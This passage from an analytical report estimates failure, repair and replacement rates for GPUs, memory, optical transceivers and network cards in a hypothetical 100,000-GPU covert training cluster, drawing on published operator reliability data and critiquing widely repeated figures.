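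The paper also states that hardware faults require taking a server out of use "in 37% of cases". This can't be a share of all errors, because a restart cures 73% of them and the two figures add up to more than 100%. If it means 37% of the errors that a restart doesn't cure, only about one error in ten requires removing a server. The share of the most resource-intensive tasks that ended abnormally, 43.4%, depends on how large and long those tasks were, so it can't be converted into a failure rate.

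IBM's count is narrower, covering server crashes. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2% of servers in Vela, a cluster of A100 servers, crashed per month on average over two years, with a worst case of 5%. *ReviveMoE* (2026) restates this as "hardware failure rates of 2-5% per month", which makes the worst case look like part of the normal range and obscures that IBM was counting crashes.

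The average is 0.66 crashes per 1,000 servers per day, or one per 292,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 250 servers would crash each month in the reference cluster, or about eight a day. The worst case would be about 21 a day. Many of these servers would need substantial repairs. The main cause of crashes at IBM was failure of the board that holds the GPUs, followed by failures in the connections between GPUs. In most such cases, the vendor had to fix or replace the system. IBM's own staff could replace failed memory modules, which was quicker.

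IBM's crash rate leaves out hardware faults that don't bring down a server, such as corrupted HBM or a failed network port. In one case, a power fault in a single server slowed a 768-GPU job almost threefold without crashing it. The most frequent problem in IBM's records was a PCIe link running below its proper speed, but a reset fixed at least 95% of those cases. The crash rate is therefore a minimum for servers that need repair, but adding every hardware-related alert to it would overstate technicians' work.

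### New clusters and the B200

Lablup, a South Korean software company, analysed 55 days of records from a cluster of 63 servers with eight B200s each. The B200 is one generation newer than the H100. The main training job used 60 servers, leaving three spare.

The results depend heavily on what counts as a failure:

- The job ended abnormally 23 times, with an average of 56.2 hours of training between these endings. That is one per 27,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice the Llama 3 rate. Some of these were deliberate stops by operators.
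- The monitoring records show 17 failure events. Faults in NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, were the largest identified group, with five events.
- Counting each affected server separately gives 21 failures. Of these, 13 were GPU hardware failures, four were servers that had slowed down, and four had no known cause.

The 504 B200 GPUs had 13 hardware failures, or one per 51,200 GPU-hours, compared with one GPU-related interruption per 79,200 GPU-hours in the Llama 3 run. With only 13 failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from one per 30,000 GPU-hours to one per 96,000. That range includes the Llama 3 rate, so the difference doesn't show that B200s are less reliable.

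The failures were also concentrated in a few machines. Lablup could determine the time and server for ten of the GPU failures, which occurred on only seven servers. One server failed three times in six weeks. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was excluded from a large job, often because operators had noticed that it was slow. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs, reports that machines that have failed are more likely to fail again "even after repair". The cluster's operators leave such machines out of large training runs. A covert cluster with few replacement servers might have to keep using them.

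Operators also need time to learn to run new hardware. *SIGMA* (2025) covers five months on a cluster of 1,688 to 2,144 newly introduced accelerators. Disruptions frequently interrupted jobs at first, and reliability improved once the operators began testing servers before each job and isolating the faulty ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether each new generation of chips is less reliable. According to research cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), A100s run on average 3.2 times as long between memory errors as H100s. But the hardware can correct some memory errors without stopping a job, and Meta's later H100 run had almost the same interruption rate as the better of its two A100 clusters.

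### Rack-scale systems

In a rack-scale system, one fault can affect many more GPUs. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 as a rack with 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs, and nine switch trays, each with two switch chips. Every GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each switch chip.

If a switch chip fails, each of the 72 GPUs loses one of its 18 connections, or about 6% of its bandwidth within the rack. If a whole switch tray fails, each GPU loses 11%. A similar fault in an ordinary server would affect only eight GPUs. The training job may crash when a connection drops, even if most of the bandwidth remains.

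A failed compute tray directly removes four GPUs, half as many as a failed eight-GPU server. But if a job needs a complete rack, it can't use the other 68 GPUs either. Operators can avoid this by keeping some trays in each rack spare. If 2% of trays were out of service at any time and their faults were independent, about 30% of racks would be missing at least one tray, but only 0.5% would be missing three or more. A job that needs only 16 of each rack's 18 trays could therefore use almost every rack.

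Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this arrangement. The company used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for its main work and ran lower-priority work on the two spare trays. Its main training run used 6,144 GB300s, which would occupy 96 racks. A cluster with 100,000 GPUs in use would need 1,563 such racks and 112,500 installed GPUs, so it would contain many of its own spares.

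The run lasted 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work. In the remaining 20.2 days, the job had to recover 103 times, or once per 28,900 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 17 minutes. Training typically resumed after about 10 minutes, but a restart took roughly an hour in all because training was slow to regain full speed. In 19 cases, the job crashed again before reaching full speed.

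These figures don't show that rack-scale systems fail more often than ordinary servers. Some of the 103 recoveries followed software faults, such as login credentials that expired during the run. Reflection AI also reports several power failures that shut down its entire fleet, though it doesn't say how many recoveries they caused. In the company's experience, how often runs were interrupted depended more on the cluster than on the training software.

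Reflection AI does confirm that faults can spread across a rack and beyond. Failed switches caused most of the NVLink faults, and one fault during a later run on about 10,500 GPUs took down several racks at once. Software automatically resolved 89 of that run's 99 recorded failures, but Reflection AI cautions that these records don't measure how often failures occur.

The number of GPUs that a fault disables does not reliably indicate how much repair work is needed. Repairing one power supply might restore several racks, while four failed GPUs in different racks could require four separate repairs.

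### Comparing the rates

The table converts the published figures to common units. For the GB300 racks, it treats every eight GPUs as one server.

| Operator and source | Hardware | Period | What was counted | GPU-hours per event | Events per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, *MegaScale* | Over 10,000 GPUs, probably A100 generation | Several weeks | Restarts of one job | 50,000–134,000 | 1.4–3.8 |
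| ByteDance, Wan and colleagues | 9,600 GPUs, H100 generation | Three months | Unplanned incidents in one job | 134,000 | 1.4 |
| ByteDance, Wan and colleagues | 9,600 GPUs, H100 generation | One month | Unplanned incidents in one job | 73,500 | 2.6 |
| Alibaba, He and colleagues | Typical set of 128 GPUs | Not stated | Failures of any kind | 3,100–21,500 | 8.9–63 |
| IBM | A100 servers | Two years | Server crashes | 292,000 (worst case 117,000) | 0.66 (worst case 1.6) |
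| Lablup | 480 B200s | 55 days | Abnormal endings of one job | 27,000 | 7.1 |
| Lablup | 504 B200s | 55 days | GPU hardware failures | 51,200 | 3.8 |
| Reflection AI | 6,144 GB300s | 20.2 days | Recoveries of one job | 28,900 | 6.6 |

The three ByteDance rows, Lablup's abnormal endings and Reflection AI's recoveries are comparable with one another and with Meta's rates because they all count stops in a large training job. The comparison is imperfect because ByteDance's two later rows exclude planned changes and probably some simple restarts. Even with planned changes included, the jobs in those two rows had one incident per 118,500 and 55,300 GPU-hours, so they ran roughly two to four times as many GPU-hours between stops as the jobs on newer hardware.

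These results support the reference cluster's range of 29 to 80 interruptions a day. The B200 and GB300 runs imply 83 to 89, slightly above the high case, and ByteDance's two later jobs imply 18 to 33, around the low case. A covert cluster using recently released chips would probably start near the high end, and its operators would have less outside help to bring the rate down.

All the failure rates with an identified chip are for Nvidia hardware. A covert Chinese cluster might use Huawei's Ascend chips, and Google's TPUs are another alternative. Both differ from Nvidia's GPUs in design and connections, so an analyst should allow a wider range of failure rates for them, especially in the first months.

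IBM's crash figures and Lablup's GPU failure figures include faulty hardware whether or not it stopped a particular job, so they belong in a separate comparison. Together with ByteDance's evictions, they give a first estimate of how many servers a day would need attention in the reference cluster: 8 based on IBM's average, 17 to 28 based on ByteDance's evictions, and 47 (95% interval 25 to 80) based on Lablup's GPU failures. IBM's figure understates total repairs because it covers only crashes, while ByteDance's includes some servers that had nothing wrong with them.

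## Which failures require a new GPU

In the reference cluster, between 8 and 47 servers a day would need attention, but many of them would return to service with the same GPUs. Operators try several cheaper remedies before they replace a GPU, and they seldom publish how many they replace. Analysts have to infer the replacement rate from counts of errors and interruptions, which include failures that were fixed without a new GPU.

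### From restart to return

The quickest remedy is to restart the job on the same hardware. This works when a fault has stopped the program but left the hardware usable, as when a network link drops for a moment. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) calls these "hardware-operable failures", as distinct from fatal failures, which require somebody to reset, repair or replace the hardware. At ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of the failures in 19 large jobs. He et al. put the figure at 73% for Alibaba.

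Part of that gap may come from what ByteDance does before it restarts a job. Its software immediately removes a server if a routine check has already identified the fault, such as a GPU that no longer responds. Wan and colleagues report that these direct removals resolved 32.5% of failures. Returning to an earlier version of the code resolved another 9.2%, and 1.2% required a test that replays the job on small groups of servers. The 32.5% includes servers with faulty disks or network equipment, so it doesn't measure GPU failures alone.

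If a restart fails, the operator can reset the GPU or reboot the whole server. The most detailed public record of these steps comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of error logs from Delta's 848 A100 and A40 GPUs. It reports 2,987 errors in the NVLink connections between GPUs, which typically call for a reset. It also reports 2,136 errors in the GPU system processor, which handles management tasks for the GPU. Nearly all of these left the GPU unusable until staff rebooted the server. Delta's staff usually reset the whole server even when only one GPU had a problem, to keep the server's software in a consistent state.

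A reboot can also hide a fault without fixing it. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance GPU that diagnostic software had flagged for a memory fault. After a reboot, the GPU passed every offline test, but the same fault came back a month later.

A GPU can work around some memory faults by itself. Its error-correcting code repairs single wrong bits, but it detects and cannot repair a double-bit error, in which two bits in the same protected block are wrong. After a double-bit error, the GPU marks the faulty row of memory and replaces it with a spare row at the next reset. On Delta, this worked after about half of the 32 double-bit errors. When it failed, the GPU could sometimes contain the error by ending the affected program and blocking that part of the memory. Together, these mechanisms kept the GPU running in 70.6% of cases. According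 to Nvidia, an uncorrectable error on chips older than the A100 affected every program running on the GPU.

Some faults need a technician but no new parts. The Delta logs contain 31 cases of a GPU that had "fallen off the bus", meaning the server could no longer reach it. Cui and colleagues write that the cause is often a loose connection to the motherboard, or a contact that failed after repeated heating and cooling. Reseating the module might fix many of these cases, but the logs do not record how many.

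Stress tests come next and can take much longer than the earlier steps. After one ByteDance job hung, the software removed six servers. Several days of testing found defective computing cores in two of them, so the other four were apparently healthy.

A GPU that fails these tests, or keeps causing problems after passing them, goes back to the manufacturer. Delta's staff replace GPUs that repeatedly fail to swap in spare memory rows. None of these records gives the share of all faults that end in a return, and multiplying the percentages above wouldn't give it, because each applies to a different set of faults.

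### What the annual rates measure

Three published counts of GPU faults give very different annual rates. The table shows each count divided by GPU-years, the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time in years.

| Record | What was counted | Events | GPU-years | Events per 100 GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run | Interruptions from faulty GPUs and HBM | 220 | 2,424 | 9.1 |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU run | Interruptions from HBM, GPU compute, on-chip memory and thermal faults | 214 | 6,460 | 3.3 |
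| ByteDance's platform | Incidents labelled "GPU memory error" or "GPU unavailable" | 264 | 50,000 | 0.5 |

The Llama 3 figure counts interruptions, and one GPU can cause several. Some of the 72 HBM interruptions were probably contained memory errors, which end a program but leave the GPU usable. So 9.1% is likely to be well above the share of GPUs that Meta replaced, though it is not a strict upper limit because the count excludes GPUs that failed a health check before they joined the job.

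The 32,000-GPU run has the same problems, and Meta's stricter screening probably kept more bad GPUs out of the count. If all 122 PCIe interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list were GPU faults, the rate would rise to 5.2%.

ByteDance's 0.5% is the least reliable of the three rates. It is based on all of the platform's roughly 200,000 GPUs running for the full three months, and would double if only half of them did. It also leaves out any broken GPUs among the 19,968 incidents labelled as CUDA errors. For ByteDance's two long jobs on 9,600 GPUs, the rates would have been 5.4% and 9.0% a year if every server removed after an explicit failure had needed one new GPU. The true rates must be lower, since disks and network equipment caused some of those removals.

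Meta published a count of interruptions for Llama 3 and no annual failure rate for GPUs, but press reports have treated the figure as the share of chips that die. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, in Tom's Hardware, converted the 220 interruptions into an annual failure rate of about 9% and a three-year rate of about 27%. AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) later attributed the 9% to Meta's study. Even if each interruption had meant a dead chip, tripling the annual rate would count some positions in the cluster twice. At a constant 9.1% a year, about 24% of the original GPUs would fail within three years.

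### Repeat offenders

A few bad GPUs can produce a large share of the errors. In the 32,000-GPU run, seven servers caused the 37 corruption interruptions, an average of more than five each. If each server had one bad GPU, an analyst who assumed that every interruption required a replacement would order 37 GPUs instead of seven.

Errors in Delta's logs are even more concentrated in a few GPUs. The logs record nearly 39,000 errors in total across three types: double-bit errors, failed row replacements and memory errors that the GPU could not contain. Six GPUs had double-bit errors, four had failed row replacements and four had uncontained errors, so at most 14 of the 848 GPUs were involved, or 0.7% a year. One GPU produced 99% of the uncontained errors.

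However, not every count of interruptions should be divided by five. Corruption repeats because it is hard to trace, so the faulty GPU stays in use. An HBM fault usually comes with an error code that identifies the GPU, so the operator can remove it after the first or second interruption.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption almost always leads to replacing the GPU, because the underlying fault is usually permanent. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 corrupting GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Ten were found in offline tests that used real training workloads, and the other 13 disrupted training. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint. The training error jumped suddenly in several runs, at different steps, while the others ran normally. This suggested a hardware fault, because a software bug would typically have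 caused a failure at the same step each time.

These GPUs are hard to find because the error may depend on the exact calculation and the numbers involved. When the team replayed the work that had first raised suspicion, some GPUs failed every time and others only once in 100 million attempts. Hardware diagnostic tools caught 30% of the bad GPUs, and GPU-Burn, a common stress test, caught 20%. The errors did not show up in temperature readings, clock speeds or counts of memory errors.

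ByteDance detects GPUs that corrupt calculations by repeating the training. Its system splits the cluster in half and gives both halves the same data. If all the hardware is healthy, the results should match bit for bit. A mismatch identifies a suspect group of servers, which the operator removes so that training can resume within an hour. Engineers then replay the work on the suspect group, find the first calculation that differs, and trace it to a single GPU. The system had found 40 corrupting GPUs by the time the team submitted its paper.

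Lei and colleagues provide the best basis for a rate. Their system checked a sample of calculations during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and other methods found one more faulty GPU. That is 14 GPUs in about 4,000 GPU-years, or 0.35% a year. The equivalent figure for Meta's 32,000-GPU run is about 0.1%, assuming one bad GPU in each of the seven servers. Meta may have missed some faulty GPUs, since only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible training failure.

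All the incidents that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same GPUs. The vendor's diagnostics identified only two of the eight faulty machines that the team retested, partly because ordinary screening had already removed the more obvious cases. One fault was a flipped bit in HBM that the error-correcting code had missed, so the code evidently does not protect memory completely. Zheng and colleagues had ruled out memory as a source of corruption in their cases because of this protection.

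### Early failures and ageing

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists three origins of permanent faults. Some chips leave the factory with a defect that the tests missed, some have a weak spot that fails under the stress of early use, and others wear out as their circuits degrade. The first two cause failures when a cluster is new, and wear causes them later.

Reliability engineers often describe this pattern with a Weibull distribution, which Lockwood lists among the basic tools for fitting failure times. The failure rate at age t is

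h(t) = (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1)

where η sets the timescale. The rate falls with age if k is less than 1, stays constant if k equals 1, and rises if k is greater than 1. A population with both early defects and wear needs at least two such curves, so its failure rate falls at first and rises again later.

There is good evidence that many of these failures happen early. Most of Delta's double-bit errors and failed row replacements occurred while staff were testing the machine. Of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues found corrupting data at ByteDance, 25% were caught in tests before deployment and another 25% within the first two months of use.

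Ageing is harder to measure. Zheng and colleagues found only 10% of the corrupting GPUs in months three to six, but 40% at around one year. That is roughly 2.5% of cases per month, then 7%, compared with 12% per month in the first two months. Error rates usually rose once a GPU had begun to fail. The vendor's analysis pointed to electrical stress, which gradually changes circuit resistance. An Amazon study, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, also reports that healthy servers can begin to corrupt data as they age.

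The later rise is based on a few dozen cases at most, and the record ends at about one year. Some of these GPUs may also have been faulty for months before a workload exposed them. Lei and colleagues saw the opposite trend over the life of their system, with 13 incidents in the first half of the GPU-hours and five in the second. They were probably clearing a backlog of bad GPUs at first. The second half implies a rate of no more than about 0.25% of GPUs a year, which is a better guide for a fleet that already has good detection. It is still unknown whether the rate rises again after several years.

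### A100s and H100s in the field

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), a later study of Delta, found that H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s. It compared 448 A100s over 895 days with 608 H100s over 146 days. The two groups had similar temperatures and workloads, although the H100s were a little less busy.

Most of the difference comes from the amount of memory. The A100s had 40 gigabytes each and the H100s had 96, or 2.4 times as much. The average time between uncorrectable errors per gigabyte was 11.3 million hours on the A100s and 8.5 million on the H100s, so the H100s' error rate per gigabyte was only about a third higher. At that rate, a standard 80-gigabyte H100 would have an uncorrectable error every 106,000 hours, or about eight a year for every 100 GPUs.

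Few of these uncorrectable errors would require a new GPU. The H100's recovery mechanisms, mainly row replacement, dealt with 92% of them. The remaining 8% would affect about 0.7% of GPUs a year, but this estimate is uncertain because the whole H100 record contains only about 24 uncorrectable errors, about two of which went unmitigated.

Other parts of the H100 were more reliable than the same parts of the A100. The H100s had only three recorded errors in the GPU system processor and none in NVLink. Memory was therefore the main cause of GPU-related job failures on the H100s, whereas other GPU hardware had been the main cause on the A100s. Meta's 32,000-GPU run also had more interruptions from HBM than from any other part. But Delta's H100s share modules with Nvidia's Grace processors, and 146 days is too short to show how they will age.

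### Claims that GPUs last one to three years

The claim that data center GPUs wear out within one to three years has a weak source. Shilov's article repeated it from a post by an investor account called Tech Fund, which attributed it to an AI architect at Google whose identity Shilov could not verify. Goedecke traced the claim to the same post and found that the investor is also anonymous. GIXtools' *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?* reports that Google called the remarks inaccurate, but BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeated the figure.

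If no GPU lasted more than three years, an operator would have to replace at least a third of them each year on average. In the reference cluster, that would be more than 33,000 a year, over three times the number expected if every GPU or HBM interruption in Llama 3's training had meant a dead GPU. If a third of the GPUs in IBM's A100 cluster failed each year, there would be about 22 failures a month for every 100 servers. But only about 2% of IBM's servers crashed each month over two years, and a broken GPU board was the most common cause. Some GPUs may have died without crashing their servers, but probably too few to explain the difference.

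This evidence mostly covers GPUs in their first two years, so it can't rule out a sharp rise in failures later. Failure rates may also depend on how operators run the chips. Jon Peddie, a graphics industry analyst quoted by GIXtools, argues that switching a chip on and off does more damage than running it steadily, because temperature changes strain its connections.

Much of the debate over how long AI chips last is about money. AFP quotes critics who put their realistic life at two or three years, partly because newer models make them obsolete, while Nvidia defends four to six years. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* rejects the shorter estimate and predicts that companies will write off their chips over five years instead of six. These accounting periods are a poor guide to how many replacements a covert cluster would need, because a cluster that can't easily buy newer chips would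 have reason to keep old ones until they break.

### Why memory is rarely a separate spare part

HBM has built-in spare rows, which an A100 can use to replace up to 512 bad ones. Nvidia lists further repair features for its newer chips. Once these repair options run out, the operator has to replace the entire GPU module. HBM failures therefore belong in the GPU replacement rate, and a separate HBM rate would count them twice.

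Ordinary server memory comes in plug-in modules that a technician can replace individually. The reference cluster has about 400,000 of them, and there is little published evidence on how often they need replacing. System memory caused two interruptions in the Llama 3 run. If Meta's servers had 32 modules each, as Nvidia's do, that is equivalent to 0.02% of modules failing per year. The replacement rate is almost certainly higher, because operators also replace modules that log many corrected errors but never stop a job.

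Meta's "lemon nodes", the servers that repeatedly made jobs fail, had about 0.7 memory faults for every GPU fault. This suggests a higher rate, although the ratio may not hold for a whole cluster. Herault's *Partial Detectors* cites a 2009 study of Google's data centers in which 8% of memory modules had at least one error each year. That figure is useful only as an upper limit, because the hardware can correct most such errors and many of the modules would have stayed in use.

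### Replacement rates for the reference cluster

All the rates below are inferences, since none of the sources reports the share of GPUs or memory modules that an operator replaced in a year.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU modules replaced per year | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Number in the reference cluster | 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Server memory modules replaced per year | 0.02% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
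| Number in the reference cluster | 80 | 2,200 | 6,500 |

The low GPU rate adds the 0.7% of H100s with unmitigated memory errors on Delta to the roughly 0.3% that silently corrupt data at ByteDance. It leaves out other GPU faults, so it suits a settled cluster whose operator repairs GPUs whenever possible. The middle rate is close to the rate in the 32,000-GPU run. It assumes that the repeated interruptions and repairable faults counted in that run roughly offset the bad GPUs that were not counted because screening caught them first. No direct evidence supports this assumption, and a true rate of 2% or 5% would not be surprising.

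The high rate counts every GPU and HBM interruption in the Llama 3 run as a dead GPU. This is too pessimistic for that run but reasonable for a less experienced operator, or one that replaces suspect GPUs without much testing. Meta's records of actual GPU swaps also support a wide range, because one of its two A100 clusters needed about three times as many swaps as the other.

The low rate for server memory comes from the Llama 3 interruptions. The middle and high rates come from applying the lemon-node ratio to the corresponding GPU rates.

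A new cluster could exceed even the high GPU rate for a while. Lablup's 13 hardware failures among 504 new B200s amount to 17% a year (95% interval 9% to 29%), although it's unclear how many of those GPUs needed replacing. Replacements could also outnumber failed GPUs, because all eight GPUs in a server share a board. IBM's vendor sometimes had to replace a whole system after a board failure, which could mean eight new GPUs for one fault.

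## Failures of optical transceivers, cables and network cards

The reference cluster would have about 136,000 to 350,000 optical transceivers, depending on the network design, and may have more transceivers than GPUs. Technicians can replace each transceiver separately, so an estimate of annual failures starts with the number of transceivers.

### Counting transceivers

The count depends mainly on how many layers of switches the cluster needs. If every switch has k ports and every layer carries the full traffic of the GPUs, a network with L layers can connect at most

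2(k/2)^L

According to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, two layers of 128-port switches can connect 8,192 GPUs, and three can connect 524,288. The reference cluster therefore needs three layers. Some of Nvidia's switches for H100 clusters have only 64 ports. Three layers of those can connect 65,536 GPUs, so the reference cluster would need a fourth.

A full-capacity network has one link per GPU in each layer, so a three-layer network for 100,000 GPUs needs 300,000 links. Each fibre link needs a transceiver port at both ends, which makes 600,000 ports, or six per GPU. The number of modules is smaller because switches often use twin-port modules, which serve two links each. With these, each GPU accounts for one single-port module at the server and 2.5 twin-port modules at the switches, or 3.5 modules in total. The same method gives 46,080 modules for a two-layer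 cluster of 18,432 GPUs, which matches the number Patel and colleagues list.

Copper can replace the fibre between a server and a switch in the same rack. Patel and Nishball describe a design that puts the bottom-layer switches in the middle of the rack, so that copper makes up a quarter to a third of the network. Operators can also use fewer links in the top layer. In a Meta network that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the links between large groups of racks have 1/2.8 of the capacity of the links within a group.

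| Design for 100,000 GPUs, three layers | Fibre links | Transceiver ports | Transceiver modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre throughout | 300,000 | 600,000 | 350,000 |
| Copper within the rack | 200,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Copper within the rack, top layer thinned by 2.8 | 136,000 | 271,000 | 136,000 |

These counts exclude the separate networks for storage and management, and any links between buildings. They are based on one 400-gigabit network card port per GPU. The full-capacity design also needs five switch ports per GPU, or about 3,900 switches with 128 ports each.

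### How links fail and what fixes them

Dust is a common cause of faults in optical links. Light crosses a small gap in a plug-in transceiver, and *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) notes that particles in this gap can make the link flap. Cleaning the fibre ends fixes the fault without a new part, though Patel and colleagues write that technicians can spend considerable time on it. The laser is often the first part to fail, and in an ordinary transceiver the whole module must then be replaced. Network cards can also overheat.

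Other links stay up but slow down. Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, call these "gray failures" and list overheating, network card errors and gradual decay of the optical link among the causes. Congestion can have the same effect without any broken hardware. In one study cited in *MCCL*, such slowdowns lasted 72 minutes on average.

Firmware faults can look like broken hardware too. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a network card that Meta designed and installed in hundreds of thousands of servers. Early on, about 3% of the cards could not start their servers over the network, and Meta opened hundreds of repair tickets. After three weeks, engineers traced the problem to start-up software that could not handle large packets, and a software update fixed it.

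That fault and an incompatibility with a switch accounted for about 60% of all repairs to the card over ten months. The team also compared its repairs with those to vendors' cards in the same type of server:

| | Meta's card | Vendors' cards |
|---|---|---|
| Reseating attempts that fixed the problem | 63.2% | 38.8% |
| Repairs that replaced the card | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Automated diagnoses that found the right cause | 49.2% | 31.4% |

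Repairs to Meta's card seem to have used a new card less than half as often as repairs to vendors' cards, but the two software problems probably explain the difference. If none of the repairs for those problems used a new card, about 7% of the other repairs did, much the same as for vendors' cards. Either way, more than nine in ten repairs used no new card. These cards connect servers to Meta's general network. The replacement share could be higher for the cards that link GPUs, because they run hotter and carry more traffic.

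### Link flaps

Flaps are far more frequent than permanent failures. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that several links between switches flapped every minute during one very large training job. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) simulates a cluster of about 64,000 GPUs with 10 flaps a minute, a rate based on conservative worst-case estimates from real clusters. Nvidia notes that such a high rate occurred only a small fraction of the time.

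Scaled to the reference cluster, the worst case would be about 15 flaps a minute, or 22,000 a day. The number of repairs would be far lower, because a few bad links can flap repeatedly, and OpenAI found that most failed links between GPUs and switches recover within a minute. An analyst therefore can't use a log of flaps to count repairs without knowing which links stayed down or kept flapping.

### Measured failure rates

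Operators report failures per month, per device-hour or as a mean time between failures. For a part that runs all year, the annual rate is 8,760 hours divided by the mean time between failures. Meta's figure for plug-in transceivers is 550,000 hours, so

8,760 / 550,000 = 0.016, or 1.6% a year.

The table shows the main published rates, converted in the same way. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* gives the two Alibaba rates, and Patel and colleagues give the two that Meta presented for its optics at a conference in 2025.

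| Operator | Part | Published rate | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Link from network card to first switch | 0.057% a month | 0.68% |
| Alibaba | First-layer switch | 0.051% a month | 0.61% |
| Meta | 400-gigabit port on a plug-in transceiver | One per 550,000 hours | 1.6% |
| Meta | 400-gigabit port on co-packaged optics | One per 2.6 million hours | 0.34% |
| Meta | Network card, per server | 0.2–0.9 per 1,000 a month | 0.24–1.1% |

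Meta's figures for the average time between failures of plug-in transceivers ranged from 500,000 to a million hours, which means 0.9% to 1.8% fail each year. The unit is somewhat uncertain, because Patel and colleagues point out that people often quote Meta's test hours as "device hours" when they are hours for one 400-gigabit port. If the plug-in figure uses the same unit, about 3.2% of twin-port modules would fail each year.

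The network card rate excludes the two software problems. Meta's card has an independent section for each server, and one section is the nearest equivalent to an ordinary card. The network card interruptions in the Llama 3 run equate to 0.29% of cards a year, near the bottom of Meta's range.

Design targets for failure rates are much lower than these measured rates. Manufacturers often state reliability in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours. Meta's 550,000 hours is about 1,800 FIT. According to the paper on VCSELs, a type of small laser, a future link with 15% spare lasers should fall below 10 FIT, which is less than 0.01% a year. Using that target to estimate failures in today's transceivers would give a number about 180 times too low.

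Copper links are more reliable than optical links, but the margin is uncertain. Microsoft's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure* puts the failure rate of optical links at "up to 100 times" that of copper, which is an upper limit, not an average.

*SHIFT* (2025) collects figures from several companies that have published only the network's share of failures. Alibaba attributed 15.8% of its training failures to the network (9.1% to network cards and 6.7% to optics). Microsoft's Azure attributed 8.3% to the network in clusters that use InfiniBand, a type of high-speed network. The share in Meta's Llama 3 run was 10%. Network cards caused more failures than optics at Alibaba but far fewer than switches and cables at Meta, so one operator's split between parts doesn't hold for another.

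### The claim of a failure every half hour

Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that even if each link between a GPU and its first switch had a mean time to failure of five years, a new 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first job failure after 26.28 minutes. Ferrero and colleagues repeated the estimate in 2026.

Patel and Nishball assumed the five years and offered no measurement to support it. Their arithmetic is right, since five years is 2,628,000 minutes and dividing by 100,000 links gives 26.28. Their assumption implies that a fifth of the links would fail each year. At that rate, the Llama 3 run would have had about 485 link failures in 54 days, but it had only 42 interruptions from switches, cables and network cards combined.

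Alibaba's rate implies a mean time to failure of 146 years per link, so a cluster with 100,000 such links would have one fail about every 13 hours. Meta's two H100 runs give a similar result for the whole network, with one interruption every 5 to 16 hours at the size of the reference cluster. Meta's transceiver figure implies more frequent failures, with one port failing about every 3 hours if each of the 100,000 links had two plug-in ports.

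People probably still repeat the claim because a cluster of this size does stop about every half hour at the Llama 3 rate, but GPUs, memory and software cause most of those stops, and the network causes only about a tenth. The half-hour figure could also be realistic for link flaps on a network where a single flap stops the job. The figure is a poor basis for ordering parts, because it would mean replacing a part on 20,000 links a year in the first layer alone.

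### Networks that keep running after a fault

Newer designs make a link failure less damaging. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes a system that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. It splits each 800-gigabit network card into four or eight slower ports and connects each port to a separate network. The card spreads its data over hundreds of paths and stops using any path that loses data. If one of eight ports fails, the GPU loses an eighth of its network bandwidth and the job continues. According to OpenAI, the job would have failed before this change.

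Splitting the ports also lets one switch connect to many more cards. Two layers of switches can then connect 131,072 GPUs, with two-thirds as many optical parts and three-fifths as many switches as a three-layer network. Alibaba had already connected 15,000 GPUs with two layers and two planes, as summarised in @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*.

Araujo and colleagues describe a training run on 50,000 GPUs in which a faulty transceiver made four links flap at once. Training slowed by about 25% for a minute and then returned to full speed. In another run, on 75,000 GPUs, operators had to reboot four switches in the upper layer. In the reboot that the paper traces in detail, the switch was forwarding data again within two minutes and the reboot itself had no effect on the job. A job still fails if the transceiver at a server flaps, because that one transceiver carries all four of a network card's ports.

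These networks also change how operators handle repairs. OpenAI used to disable a flapping link until a technician had fixed and tested it. It now leaves the link in service and gives the repair low priority, because technicians often disturb neighbouring cables and make those links flap too. If a port on a server stays down, the operator still removes the server and reports it for repair. The design uses fewer parts and allows many repairs to wait, but dead transceivers still need replacing eventually.

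### Co-packaged optics

Co-packaged optics put the components that convert between electrical signals and light in the same package as the switch chip. This removes the plug-in transceivers at the switch, although the server end of the link may still need one.

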